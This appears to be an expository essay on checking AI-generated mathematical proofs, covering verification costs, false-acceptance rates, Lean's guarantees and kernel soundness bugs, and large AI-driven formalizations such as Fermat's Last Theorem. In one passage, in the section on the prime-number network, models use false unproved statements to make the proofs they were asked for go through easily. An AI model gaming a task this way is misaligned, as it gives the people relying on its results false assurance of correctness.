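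Models can still find errors that people have missed. Nie and colleagues used their method with leading models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its area. The method found mistakes in all 11. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions held after revision. In a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, the method also found an error that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. A model's objection is therefore worth reading, but its approval is weak evidence that a proof is correct.

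A model may also agree with a false statement and write a proof of it. In First Proof, the statement in the seventh problem was false, and all four systems identified it as false and gave counterexamples. But Momus, whose run had timeouts, produced arguments for false statements on the first and eighth problems. Asking for a proof in one session and a disproof in another is an easy precaution, because the two answers cannot both be right, even if both are convincing.

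### What each correct proof costs

Suppose that a proof is right with probability p, costs g to generate and costs v to check. Ten such proofs cost 10(g + v), and on average 10p of them are right. Each correct proof therefore costs about

(g + v) / p

First Proof's third batch gives realistic values for g and p. GPT-6 Astra alone cost about $4 per problem and solved 70% of them, while ProofCouncil cost about $189 per problem and solved 90%. If a check costs $800, or eight hours of an expert's time at $100 an hour, each correct proof costs about $1,150 with Astra alone and $1,100 with ProofCouncil. ProofCouncil is slightly cheaper despite its higher computing bill because the expert reads fewer wrong proofs. If a check costs only $100, Astra alone is cheaper, at about $150 per correct proof compared with $320. The two options break even at about $645 per check.

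The formula assumes that wrong proofs take as long to check as right ones, but the quick tests can expose a wrong proof sooner. Suppose that one proof in ten is right and a full check takes eight hours. Checking every proof in full takes 80 hours for each correct one. If the reader can reject the nine wrong ones in an hour each, the total falls to 17 hours.

A system can also save readers time by declining a problem it can't solve. Because Siege declined five problems in the third batch, experts read only 1.7 of its proofs for each correct one. If it had submitted wrong proofs for those five, they would have read 3.3.

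When a proof is very unlikely to be correct, an expert may reasonably refuse to check it. Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, sent a number theory journal a long paper claiming to prove that no three-by-three magic square can consist of nine different square numbers. In a magic square, every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. The reviewer did not look for an error, explaining that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain a subtle one and that few number theorists would agree to search for it. If 1% of such papers were right and each took 40 hours to check, experts would need 4,000 hours of checking for each correct proof.

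### How many wrong proofs get through

A false acceptance is a wrong proof that passes the check applied to it. Suppose that a checker accepts every correct proof and misses a share m of the wrong ones. The share of accepted proofs that are wrong is then

(1 − p)m / (p + (1 − p)m)

For example, if 1,000 proofs are checked with p = 0.1 and m = 0.1, the checker accepts all 100 correct proofs and 90 of the 900 wrong ones, so 47% of the accepted proofs are wrong. With p = 0.7 and the same m, it accepts 700 correct proofs and 30 wrong ones, so 4% are wrong. The checker's approval is therefore much stronger evidence that a proof is correct when most of the proofs were right to begin with.

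The table gives the share that is wrong for other values, again as an illustration. The third column uses m = 0.42, the share of wrong First Proof solutions that got past Nie and colleagues' two-stage method before the extra training.

| Proofs right before checking | Wrong share if the check misses 10% | Wrong share if the check misses 42% | Wrong share after two independent checks that each miss 10% |
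|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 79% | 8% |
| 30% | 19% | 49% | 2% |
| 50% | 9% | 30% | 1% |
| 70% | 4% | 15% | Under 1% |

The last column shows how much a second check could help. In the first example, a second check that also misses a tenth of wrong proofs would let through only 9 of the 90 that passed the first check, so 9 of 109 accepted proofs, or 8%, would be wrong. This assumes that the second checker is as likely to catch a wrong proof the first one missed as any other wrong proof.

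Two models trained on similar text may tend to miss the same errors. If the second checker missed half of those 90 proofs, 45 would remain and 31% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If it missed all of them, the second check would achieve nothing. In the phase-retrieval study, for example, five separate agents approved essentially the same wrong argument. A different kind of check, such as a numerical test, a specialist's reading or a formal proof, is more likely to catch an error that a model missed.

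Even a weak filter can save experts some reading, as long as they still check the proofs that pass. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the number of proofs an expert must review to find a correct one. If one proof in ten is correct, an expert without a filter reads ten. With the rejection rates they measured on First Proof, and 5% of correct proofs wrongly rejected, simple voting reduces this to about seven and the two-stage method to about five.

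### Erdős problem 1196

These calculations matter most to people who cannot check a proof themselves. The most famous success by one of them came in April 2026, when Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 on the Erdős list (Scientific American, *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*).

The problem is about primitive sets, in which no number divides another. For example, {4, 6, 9} is primitive but {4, 6, 12} is not. Erdős, András Sárközy and Endre Szemerédi conjectured that if every member of a primitive set is at least x, the sum of 1/(n log n) over all n in the set can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as x grows. According to heise online's *Creative solution*, the best earlier result, which Jared Lichtman proved in 2023, left a gap of about 40% to the conjectured limit.

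Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro only the statement of the problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* says the model took about 80 minutes to find a solution and another 30 to write it up. Tao wrote on the problem's forum that the work revealed a new connection between the structure of whole numbers and Markov processes, which are random processes whose next step depends only on their current state.

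Lichtman, Tao, Price and five others then wrote a paper to explain the proof and develop its method, which Price could not be expected to do without specialists. Tao announced the paper in the What's new post *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (2026). An amateur could therefore contribute to an important result, but it helped that the problem was well known and that experts on it were willing to read the solution.

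In August 2026 Tao wrote that sites such as the Erdős database already held dozens of AI-generated proofs. He thought many were probably correct, but for a substantial number no expert had yet volunteered to check and vouch for them. In several cases, the people who submitted the proofs said they were not qualified to do so themselves.

The earlier formula shows why experts might hesitate to check these proofs. Suppose an amateur tries 100 open problems, the model writes a proof that looks complete for each, and two are right, which matches the upper end of the success rate Tao quoted in March. A model grader that misses 42% of wrong proofs would approve the two correct ones and about 41 wrong ones. The amateur could not tell them apart, and an expert would have to read about 21 proofs for each correct one. Henry Cohn, whom Nie and colleagues cite, warns that people who produce AI solutions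 without verifying them can shift a great deal of work onto other mathematicians. Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, doubts that many would accept this work, since checking so many papers of this kind sounds boring.

Non-experts cannot rescue a workable strategy from a wrong proof the way the phase-retrieval researchers did, but they can try to have a proof formalized. The reviewer who declined to check Fukui's magic-square paper suggested that Fukui formalize it in Lean with AI coding agents. Fukui had never written Lean, and the agents wrote most of the code over several months. Lean accepted the early steps of his argument one by one. To formalize the last step, he had to state separately a claim that the paper had passed over, and he then saw that he had no proof of it.

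## What does a proof accepted by Lean guarantee?

Lean helped Fukui by rejecting a step he could not prove. Readers of AI-generated mathematics more often have to decide what they can conclude when Lean has accepted a proof.

Acceptance means that the kernel has confirmed that the formal statement follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier theorems in the file and the libraries it imports. For the mathematician's own theorem to be true as well, several other things have to be right:

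| What readers still trust | What could go wrong | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| The axioms | Someone has assumed a false statement or left out a proof | List the axioms behind the theorem |
| Compiled code | A fast calculation gives a wrong answer | Look for it in the same list |
| The kernel | A bug lets a false proof through | Check the proof again with a separately written kernel |
| The definitions | A familiar word has an unusual meaning | Read them and try simple cases |
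| The statement | Lean has checked a different theorem | Compare it with the intended one |

### Axioms and compiled code

The quickest way to check for an unfinished proof is to search the files for the word `sorry`. This search can miss a gap in an imported library, and it does not find results that the author has declared to be axioms. The command `#print axioms`, which lists the axioms a theorem depends on, finds both. A missing proof appears in the list as `sorryAx`.

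According to Lean's reference manual, the list of axioms a proof uses should contain at most the three standard ones. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` lets mathematicians treat related objects as equal, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4. `Classical.choice` picks an element from any nonempty collection. Any other axiom needs an explanation, because the theorem is only as reliable as that assumption. The command that produces the list could also have a bug, so Rute (2025) argued on Lean's discussion forum that a separate checking program should compute the list independently.

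Some proofs contain calculations that would take the kernel too long. Authors can have Lean compile the calculation into fast machine code and accept the answer as an axiom. On 31 October 2025 Irving (2025) posted an example of how this can fail. It concerned a 64-bit number whose correct value is 2⁶⁴ − 1. The kernel calculated it correctly, but the compiled code gave 1. Together the two results show that

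1 = 18,446,744,073,709,551,615

and from a contradiction like this, Lean can prove any statement at all. Henrik Böving posted a fix less than five hours later. Current versions of Lean add a separate axiom for each compiled calculation, with `_native` in its name, so readers can see exactly which answers they are taking on trust.

### When the statement means something else

A formal statement can differ from what the mathematician meant. This error is called misformalization, and a list of the axioms a proof uses cannot reveal it. Lean's conventions for arithmetic make it easy to misformalize a statement by accident.

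Lean's natural numbers are 0, 1, 2 and so on, with no negative numbers. Subtracting one natural number from another still has to give a natural number, so Lean stops at zero and takes 3 − 5 to be 0. Now consider the fact that √2 is irrational, which means that no positive whole numbers x and y satisfy x² = 2y². Someone might move everything to one side and ask for a solution of x² − 2y² = 0:

```lean
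import Mathlib

theorem sqrt_two_looks_rational :
    ∃ x y : ℕ, 0 < y ∧ x ^ 2 - 2 * y ^ 2 = 0 :=
  ⟨1, 1, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

The proof uses x = 1 and y = 1. The left side is 1 − 2, which Lean evaluates to 0 for natural numbers, so the proof is valid. The theorem looks like a claim that √2 is rational, but it only means that x² is at most 2y² for some x and y. If the author replaces ℕ with ℤ, the integers, 1 − 2 is −1 and the proof fails.

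Lean similarly takes any number divided by zero to be zero, so x = 0 solves 1/x = 0, which has no solution in ordinary mathematics. An inequality such as f(x)/g(x) ≤ 1 also holds automatically wherever g(x) is zero. These conventions do not make Lean inconsistent, because the theorem that x/x = 1 still requires x to be non-zero. They save authors from proving at every division that the denominator is not zero, but a reader who doesn't know them can misunderstand a statement.

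Contradictory assumptions are more dangerous because they make every conclusion provable. Suppose that an author wants to study functions whose values are always smaller than their inputs, and assumes that f(n) < n for every natural number n. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so the assumption includes f(0) < 0, which is impossible. The author can now "prove" the Riemann hypothesis in one line:

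```lean
theorem riemann_for_free (f : ℕ → ℕ)
    (h : ∀ n, f n < n) : RiemannHypothesis :=
  absurd (h 0) (Nat.not_lt_zero _)
```

Lean accepts this proof, which uses no `sorry` and no unusual axiom, but the theorem is about functions with a property that no function has. Authors can guard against this mistake by giving an example that satisfies every assumption. Here, the attempt would fail at n = 0, and they would notice the problem.

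In Erdős problem 124, the formal statement was easier than the question mathematicians cared about. The problem concerns whole numbers of at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7, and the sums formed by adding distinct powers of each. It asks whether these sums include every sufficiently large whole number when the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each number d, add up to at least 1, as they do here (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1). Erdős had posed it in more than one form. The harder form excludes small powers, including d⁰ = 1, and requires the numbers to have no common factor. In late 2025 Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, proved the easier form in Lean. The proof was valid but left the harder question open. The informal problem was already ambiguous, so even a faithful translation could not have removed the ambiguity.

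### Who checks the statement

*Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's checklist for people who think they have proved a theorem, warns that a theorem's name may not match what it states. Anyone can write a complicated statement, call it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it. An author can also redefine the natural numbers or the plus sign so that a trivial statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathlib's maintainers have checked its statements of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem. For a theorem that Mathlib does not state, the checklist requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal version matches the claim.

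Checking a formalized statement takes much less reading than refereeing the whole proof. Ju, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification*, used AI agents to solve and formalize a problem in commutative algebra from 2014. They write that once the proof compiles, people only have to check the main statement and the definitions it depends on. Nobody has to check the definitions that occur only inside the proof, because a mistake in one cannot make the main statement false.

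Comparing the formal statement with the informal one can still be difficult. AFM's *Aims and scope*, the policy of the journal *Annals of Formalized Mathematics*, calls this comparison an "inherently human part" of reviewing. Authors must explain potential mismatches and link the two versions where they can.

AI agents can do some of this comparison first. In *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), one agent compares three versions of each target theorem: the researchers' original statement, the prose in the formalization plan and the Lean code. It cannot edit any of them. It does this before other agents start on the proofs, so that they don't waste work proving lemmas for a wrong target. In three runs, the system proved all seven target theorems from two papers on Erdős problems, including problem 1196. The reviewing agent can still approve a wrong statement.

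### Keeping the statement apart from the proof

A statement is easier to check when it is separate from thousands of lines of proof. AxiomProver, a system from Axiom Math, therefore writes the formal statement in one file and the proof in another. Granville (2026) describes working with the company on *A sum formula for finite subspaces in function fields*, for which AxiomProver translated his prose proof of one theorem into Lean and improved some of his inequalities. *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026) similarly recommends a separate directory of statements for every autoformalization project, because many people who now produce Lean proofs with AI are new to Lean and may not know what can go wrong.

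Separate files also make it possible to check automatically that the author has not changed the statement. Lean's manual distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which contain code that tricks the user or exploits bugs. It puts AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed in the second group. For these it recommends a program called Comparator, which works as follows:

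1. Someone the reader trusts writes a challenge file. It contains the definitions and the statement, with `sorry` in place of the proof.
2. The author of the proof supplies a solution file that contains the same statement with its proof.
3. Comparator builds the solution in a sandbox, a closed environment that keeps the solution's code away from the rest of the computer.
4. It exports the finished proof in a simple format, and one or more kernels check it outside the sandbox.

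The solution passes only if its statement and all the definitions it depends on match the challenge exactly, every kernel accepts the proof, and the proof uses only permitted axioms. The commutative algebra result passed this check. Anthropic's August results related to the zeta function also passed, according to the timeline on the website of the Lean FRO (Focused Research Organization), the non-profit that develops Lean.

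The sandbox is necessary because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean is checking it. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a very short "proof" for which Lean's editor displayed the blue check marks that normally indicate a proved theorem. The security company had found a flaw in a function that extracts parts of a text, not in Lean's kernel. The flaw affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1, and version 4.34.0-rc1 fixes it.

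### Bugs in the kernel

The kernel is small so that people can examine it. Lean can also export proofs, so people can write other programs to check them. In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn explains that such a program does not have to rely on the rest of Lean, including its editor, tactics and flexible notation. In its 2026 slides, the Lean FRO argues for having several kernels, because if one accepts a proof that another rejects, at least one has a bug.

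In summer 2026, people found several soundness bugs, errors that let a kernel accept a false statement. Patrick Hulin found one with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), released on 22 July, fixed it. To exploit this bug, malicious code had to run in the same process as the kernel, so the bug did not affect people who used Comparator.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. According to the conjecture, you can start with any positive whole number and always reach 1 by repeatedly halving the number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The disproof contained no `sorry`, and Lean accepted it. So did a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, which Chris Bailey had written in another programming language.

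skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes an explanation of the bug by Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean. When a Lean file defines a new type of object, the kernel sometimes builds an auxiliary type from it. If the definition had a parameter that its parts never used, that parameter disappeared from the auxiliary type, and the kernel did not check it. An author could put a nonsensical expression there and derive a contradiction. Lean normally catches such an expression before it reaches the kernel, so the exploit had to send the definition to the kernel directly.

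Nanoda did check that parameter. It accepted the disproof because of an unrelated bug, which its developers had fixed before Kumar published. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later, and Lean FRO's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) came out the same day. Its release notes warn that this bug could get past Comparator and advise users to update nanoda as well.

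Lean's release notes of 21 August describe further soundness fixes. In one case, the kernel accepted a false proof because it failed to reject an expression when it could not determine what kind of object the expression was. Nanoda accepted the false proof too. The developers believe that lean4lean, another independent kernel, did not have this bug. But lean4lean had shared the bug behind the Collatz disproof, because its author had copied that part of the design from Lean's kernel.

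A second kernel therefore protects well against accidental errors, since a proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger different bugs in both programs. It offers less protection against someone who is looking for bugs in both, and AI models have made that search easier. In response, the Lean project has added nanoda, lean4lean and two formally verified kernels, whose developers have proved mathematically that the programs behave as intended. Comparator can run a proof through several of these kernels.

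People have also found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants, as Isabelle's original developer, Lawrence Paulson, notes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*. None of the bugs described here shows that an established theorem is false. The false proofs relied on strange constructions that ordinary mathematics does not use. After a bug is fixed, anyone can recheck old proofs with the corrected kernel. This is fairly quick even for a large library. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, a page of test results for one independent kernel, reports that the kernel checked all of Mathlib in about 37 minutes.

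### The Palomar registry

By August 2026 many people were posting Lean proofs online, but few readers knew how to carry out all these checks. In the What's new post *Palomar*, Tao gave this as the reason for a new registry. He wrote that readers who are not Lean experts find it hard to confirm that a collection of files proves the claimed theorem. Kim Morrison launched the registry, which the Lean FRO developed with ICARM, an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics. Tao and Jeremy Avigad are among its scientific advisers.

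Palomar works roughly like a preprint server for Lean proofs. It records a fixed version of each project, so that authors cannot change the files after the check. The template that Palomar provides for authors sets out the main entry rules:

- The statement goes in a challenge file of at most 1,000 lines, and the proof goes elsewhere.
- The challenge file may use definitions only from Lean itself, Mathlib and two other approved libraries. The proof may use any library whose exact version the author specifies.
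- Authors must explain each definition that the statement needs.
- They must name their sources, describe how they used automation, and report whether anyone has reviewed the work.
- Comparator must accept the proof with Lean's kernel and two independent ones.
- The person who submits a project must be one of its authors or maintainers, or have their permission.

Someone who only wanted to know what Claude's formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem proved could read the challenge file instead of the whole formalization, which is about 14 million lines long. No Lean file may have more than 10,000 lines, so the formalization would need roughly 1,400 files or more.

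A successful check shows that the recorded proof proves the recorded statement from the permitted axioms. It does not show that the statement matches the one in the paper it came from, or that the result is new or important. Palomar also sets a minimum editorial standard, and the toy theorem in its template passes the technical checks but falls below that standard.

The disclosure rules are useful because the amount of human review varies greatly. One project prepared for Palomar is listed on Reservoir, Lean's package site. Its author says AI agents wrote and audited the Lean code, and claims no outside human review. LeanFrontier, a separate library, can add a proof without anyone reading the mathematics first. Both may contain good theorems, but readers have to check the statements for themselves.

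### The six-sphere

The six-sphere is the set of points at distance 1 from the origin in seven-dimensional space. A complex structure on it would label the points in each small region with three complex numbers, so that where regions overlap, the functions converting one set of labels to another are differentiable in the sense of complex analysis. The ordinary sphere has such a structure, with one complex number instead of three. The question of whether the six-sphere has one goes back to the mathematician Heinz Hopf and stayed open for about 80 years.

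In August 2026 an unreleased Claude model found a complex structure on the six-sphere, in a proof of about 120 pages. Claude then formalized the whole proof in Lean. Yang-Hui He believes that mathematicians now accept the result because of the formalization. This is his impression rather than a survey of specialists, but a Lean proof would understandably reassure readers of such long and new geometry.

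A geometer still needs to check the formal statement. The six-sphere has as many points as the space of all triples of complex numbers, so one can pair up their points and copy the complex structure from that space to the sphere. This is useless to a geometer, because the pairing ignores which points of the sphere are close together. If the formal statement omitted the requirement that the complex coordinates be compatible with the sphere's usual shape, one could prove it in a few lines this way. A specialist can check for that requirement without reading the 120 pages.

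Yang-Hui He concludes that trust in mathematics is "migrating from the referee to the Lean compiler", and he welcomes this. He is largely right about the correctness of individual steps, because fatigue and an author's fame don't affect a kernel's checks. His phrase "incorruptible referee" is too strong for the compiler after the bugs of that summer, but these are easier to deal with than a referee's mistakes. Developers can repair a kernel and rerun every old proof, whereas nobody can easily recheck all the papers that a careless referee approved.

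Lean does only part of a referee's work. Jiang and colleagues list questions that remain after the kernel has accepted a proof, including whether the statement is faithful to the intended theorem, whether the result is new and how its authors obtained it. Readers of a formal proof also shift some of their trust from the paper's referees to people they may never have heard of, such as the maintainers who check Mathlib's definitions and the programmers who write the kernels.

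Mathematicians do not always accept a result as soon as it has a formal proof. The solution of the Navier–Stokes problem has a Lean proof, but Yang-Hui He expects a committee to spend more than a year checking it, and he thinks the committee should.

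## How do many people and models work on one formal proof?

Because Lean checks every step, people who have never met can write parts of the same proof. In the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026), Leonardo de Moura says he thinks this is what mathematicians love most about Lean. Language models can contribute in the same way, and in 2026 they wrote the longest formal proofs so far.

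### The blueprint method

Most large Lean projects start from a blueprint. The work usually goes as follows:

1. Someone who understands the whole argument splits it into small statements and writes them up as the blueprint, which gives more detail than a paper and records which earlier statements each proof uses.
2. Contributors write the definitions and statements in Lean, with `sorry` in place of each proof.
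3. A person or a model claims one statement and proves it. The proof may use other statements in the blueprint, even if nobody has proved those yet.
4. Lean checks the proof. If it finds a gap, the contributor tries again, and everyone else can carry on in the meantime.
5. When no `sorry` remains, Lean checks the whole project together.

A theorem that Hao Huang proved in 2019 shows how a proof can be divided into parts. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners. If you choose more than half of them, at least one chosen corner has √n or more chosen neighbours. On an ordinary cube, for example, any five corners include one with at least two neighbours among the other four.

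The proof uses a matrix with a row and a column for each corner. An entry is 1 or −1 if two corners are neighbours and 0 if they are not. The matrix has eigenvalues, numbers that describe how much it stretches certain vectors. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, use this theorem to demonstrate their platform for shared formalization. The main statements are roughly these:

- One can choose the signs so that half the eigenvalues are √n and the other half are −√n.
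- If one keeps only the rows and columns of more than half the corners, the largest eigenvalue is still at least √n.
- The largest eigenvalue of such a matrix is at most the largest number of neighbours that any corner has.

The matrix for the chosen corners therefore has an eigenvalue of at least √n, so one of those corners has at least √n chosen neighbours. The step from the eigenvalue to the number of neighbours works for any network of points, so a contributor can prove it without knowing anything about cubes.

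In a post on Mastodon, Tao calls this separation of jobs "decoupling". Someone who understands the whole proof can work on the blueprint without knowing how Lean works, and a Lean expert can choose efficient definitions without knowing the subject. In an early example, Peter Scholze asked in 2020 for a formal proof of one of his own theorems because he still had small doubts about it. A team led by Johan Commelin finished the work in about eighteen months. According to the Lean FRO, the team simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

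### What still needs an expert

Lean rejects a wrong proof of a correctly stated lemma, so a project can accept work from a stranger or an unreliable model. *Special Projects*, from the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics (IPAM), describes this as removing the need to trust contributors or check their work carefully.

This applies to the proofs, but somebody still has to choose the right definitions and statements. Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of formally proved statements matched their intended meaning. On their platform, Prove2Me, people therefore review the main theorem, its definitions and the most important lemmas before the work starts. Models can then add any number of smaller lemmas that nobody has to review.

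A separate model helps reviewers who can't read Lean. It receives the Lean code but not the original text, and translates the code back into ordinary mathematics for the reviewer to compare with the source. For Erdős problem 390, for example, the model flagged that the formal statement included the case n = 0.

An expert also has to decide how to split the proof. If the pieces are too large, nobody can finish one, and if many pieces depend on a badly chosen statement, correcting it means redoing them all. LeanMarathon, a system of AI agents built by Zhang and colleagues, tries to split the proof so that correcting one wrong statement forces as few other changes as possible. The agents can also divide a lemma further if it is too hard. They proved 258 lemmas and theorems from two papers, while a commercial single-agent system failed on both papers after tens of hours. This is only one comparison,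 but it suggests that models also benefit from dividing up the work.

### The polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa theorem

Tao's first large project of this kind began in November 2023, days after he, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners proved a case of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture. The theorem is about sets of strings of 0s and 1s, added position by position without carrying. For a set A, A + A is the set of all sums of two members of A. If A is a subspace, meaning it contains 0 and all such sums, then A + A is no larger than A.

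The theorem is that a set that comes close to this must resemble a subspace. If A + A is at most K times as large as A, then A can be covered by at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A. For K = 2, this is at most 8,192 copies, however large A is.

Tao and some two dozen contributors formalized the proof in about three weeks. Earlier that autumn, Tao had formalized a shorter paper of his own, which he says took perhaps a hundred hours over a month. When another mathematician soon improved the exponent in the theorem the group had formalized from 12 to 11, contributors could change the number in the Lean files, see which steps failed and repair only those.

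### 22 million small questions

The Equational Theories Project, which Tao started in September 2024, had no single proof to divide. It asked about operations that combine any two elements of a set into a third. A law is an equation that holds for all elements, such as the commutative law x ◇ y = y ◇ x, where ◇ stands for the operation. Contributors took the 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times and asked which of them imply which others. The number of questions was

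4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942

Some implications are easy to prove. If x ◇ y = z ◇ w for all elements, setting z = y and w = x gives the commutative law. To disprove an implication, one needs an operation that obeys the first law but not the second. Averaging two numbers, for example, is commutative but not associative, because (0 ◇ 0) ◇ 4 = 2 while 0 ◇ (0 ◇ 4) = 1.

Simple programs settled nearly all the questions. There are only 16 possible operations on a set of two elements and 19,683 on a set of three, so a computer can try them all. A single operation that obeys 500 of the laws and breaks the other 4,194 disproves 500 × 4,194 = 2,097,000 implications at once. Within three weeks, fewer than a thousand questions were left. About 37% of the implications were true.

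The remaining questions needed much more human thought. Some implications fail only on infinite sets, where a program cannot try every operation. Contributors built suitable operations by hand, often by filling in an infinite table one entry at a time so that it still satisfied one law but violated the other. They also used older automated provers, which search for a proof by fixed rules instead of predicting text. The Lean version was complete in April 2025.

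Language models added little to the mathematics. They helped people write code and build web pages for exploring the results, but the older programs did far more of the proving. Those programs handle short equations with exact rules very well, so they left few questions for the language models of 2024 except the hardest ones.

### A network of papers about primes

Models have done much more in Tao's third project, the Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory Network (IEANTN). *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026) describes the plan to combine many papers about prime numbers into one "living spreadsheet" in Lean.

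The papers calculate exact limits on the errors in formulas about primes. For example, let θ(x) be the sum of log p over all primes p up to x. This sum is close to x, and Fiori, Kadiri and Swidinsky proved that

|θ(x) − x| ≤ 5.9651 × 10⁻⁷ · x

whenever x is at least e³⁰, or about 10.7 trillion. Other mathematicians put such numbers into their own calculations, so an arithmetic error in one paper can spoil the results of several others. IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* adds that the calculations are tedious and teach the people who do them very little, which makes them good work for AI. The aim is that when somebody improves one number, AI tools will update all the results that depend on it within hours or days.

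One result in the network completes the work from Tao's ChatGPT session of October 2025. It shows that the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to n is highly abundant exactly when n is at most 70, or from 81 to 96, 125 to 148 or 169 to 172. The proof uses estimates about primes for n of at least 896,932 and computer calculations for smaller n. Lean has checked the argument, which still assumes one estimate that Pierre Dusart published in 2018.

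The contributors found a few errors in the literature, most of them minor. Many published tables were wrong in the last digit because of rounding, so the Lean versions slightly weaken each bound. A 1% safety margin would raise the 5.9651 × 10⁻⁷ above to 6.0248 × 10⁻⁷, and the bound would still hold if the final 1 in 5.9651 should have been a 2.

A more serious problem was that models often used false statements in the repository to prove whatever they were asked to. The repository contains many results from the literature with `sorry` in place of a proof, and some of their Lean statements were accidentally false. Reviewers usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy. In a few cases, they found the false statement only after later, difficult results also became too easy to prove. Contributors to a project like this therefore have to trust every statement that nobody has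 proved yet, although they don't have to trust one another's finished proofs.

On 21 June 2026 Tao reported on Mastodon that AI had recently been finishing almost every task he posted for the network within hours. According to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization*, an article about the post, volunteers who knew both number theory and Lean had needed weeks to claim and finish such tasks not long before. Those weeks included waiting for a volunteer, so the time spent on the work itself fell by less than the change from weeks to hours suggests. Tao had also chosen the subject because it suited automation. He noted that the AI proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones, and that reading and organizing them had become the bottleneck.

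AI has sped up formalization in geometry too. In 2024 Maryna Viazovska and Sidharth Hariharan started a project to formalize her proof of the densest packing of equal balls in eight dimensions. The team wrote a detailed blueprint and translated part of it into Lean. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* reports that Gauss, a system from Math Inc., then helped finish the work in five days. The 24-dimensional case, at over 200,000 lines, took another two weeks. Math Inc. also sponsors IEANTN.

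### Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first proof in 1995, after he and Richard Taylor repaired a gap in an earlier version. Kevin Buzzard's project to formalize a proof was nearly two years into its five-year grant when Claude finished a formal proof in August 2026.

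Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that Claude's early attempts failed because the agents made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic then moved the work to Prove2Me, where dozens of agents worked in parallel from a shared graph of statements, each choosing an open one. People sometimes told the agents what to do first, but wrote no mathematics and no Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem.

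Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a timeline of the run, from 7 to 17 August. The agents were poor at predicting how long the work would take. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they finished the part they needed that evening.

Agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it, and this caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma after arguing that one case worked. Another agent calculated that case and found a counterexample, so nobody spent time trying to prove the lemma.

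After Prove2Me marked the theorem as proved, the team still had to check the proof as a whole, because the platform checks each proof against only the statements it uses. In principle, the proof of A could assume B while the proof of B assumed A, and both would pass. The team recompiled all 29,511 theorems, confirmed that they fitted together and built them as a single Lean project. Comparator and the independent kernel nanoda also accepted the result.

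The proof has about 13.5 million lines. One part of Claude's argument covers only prime exponents of 17 and above, so for smaller prime exponents the proof uses a formalization that four mathematicians had already completed.

### Buzzard's response

Buzzard was at a music festival in Wales when Anthropic emailed him, and at first he took the sender for a crank. He later compiled the code and ran Comparator on it himself. In Xena's *FLT* (2026), a post on his blog, he congratulates Anthropic and explains why he still has work to do. The two projects have different aims:

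| | Claude's proof | Buzzard's project |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11 days | Five years, until September 2029 |
| Goal | A complete formal proof | A proof that assumes results known by the 1980s |
| Route | Wiles's argument, as other mathematicians presented it in 1995 | A modern argument planned with Richard Taylor |
| Form | 60,474 files, almost all written by AI | A library that people review and can reuse |

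Buzzard thinks mathematicians learned "essentially nothing" new about mathematics from the formalization. He was already 99.9% sure the theorem's proof was correct, and Claude followed the published argument. He is excited by what the formalization shows about autoformalization. If AI can formalize thousands of pages in eleven days, it may soon be able to check new research as mathematicians write it. He also expects AI to expose gaps in older papers, some of which rely on results supposedly "known to the experts" that nobody has written down.

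Buzzard has a grant of £1 million and wonders whether Anthropic spent more. Anthropic reports that the successful run produced about six billion output tokens. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, they would cost $300,000, not counting the text the agents read, the failed attempts or anyone's salary. Smaller projects need far less. Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions for three days to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which says that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

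### The price of long proofs

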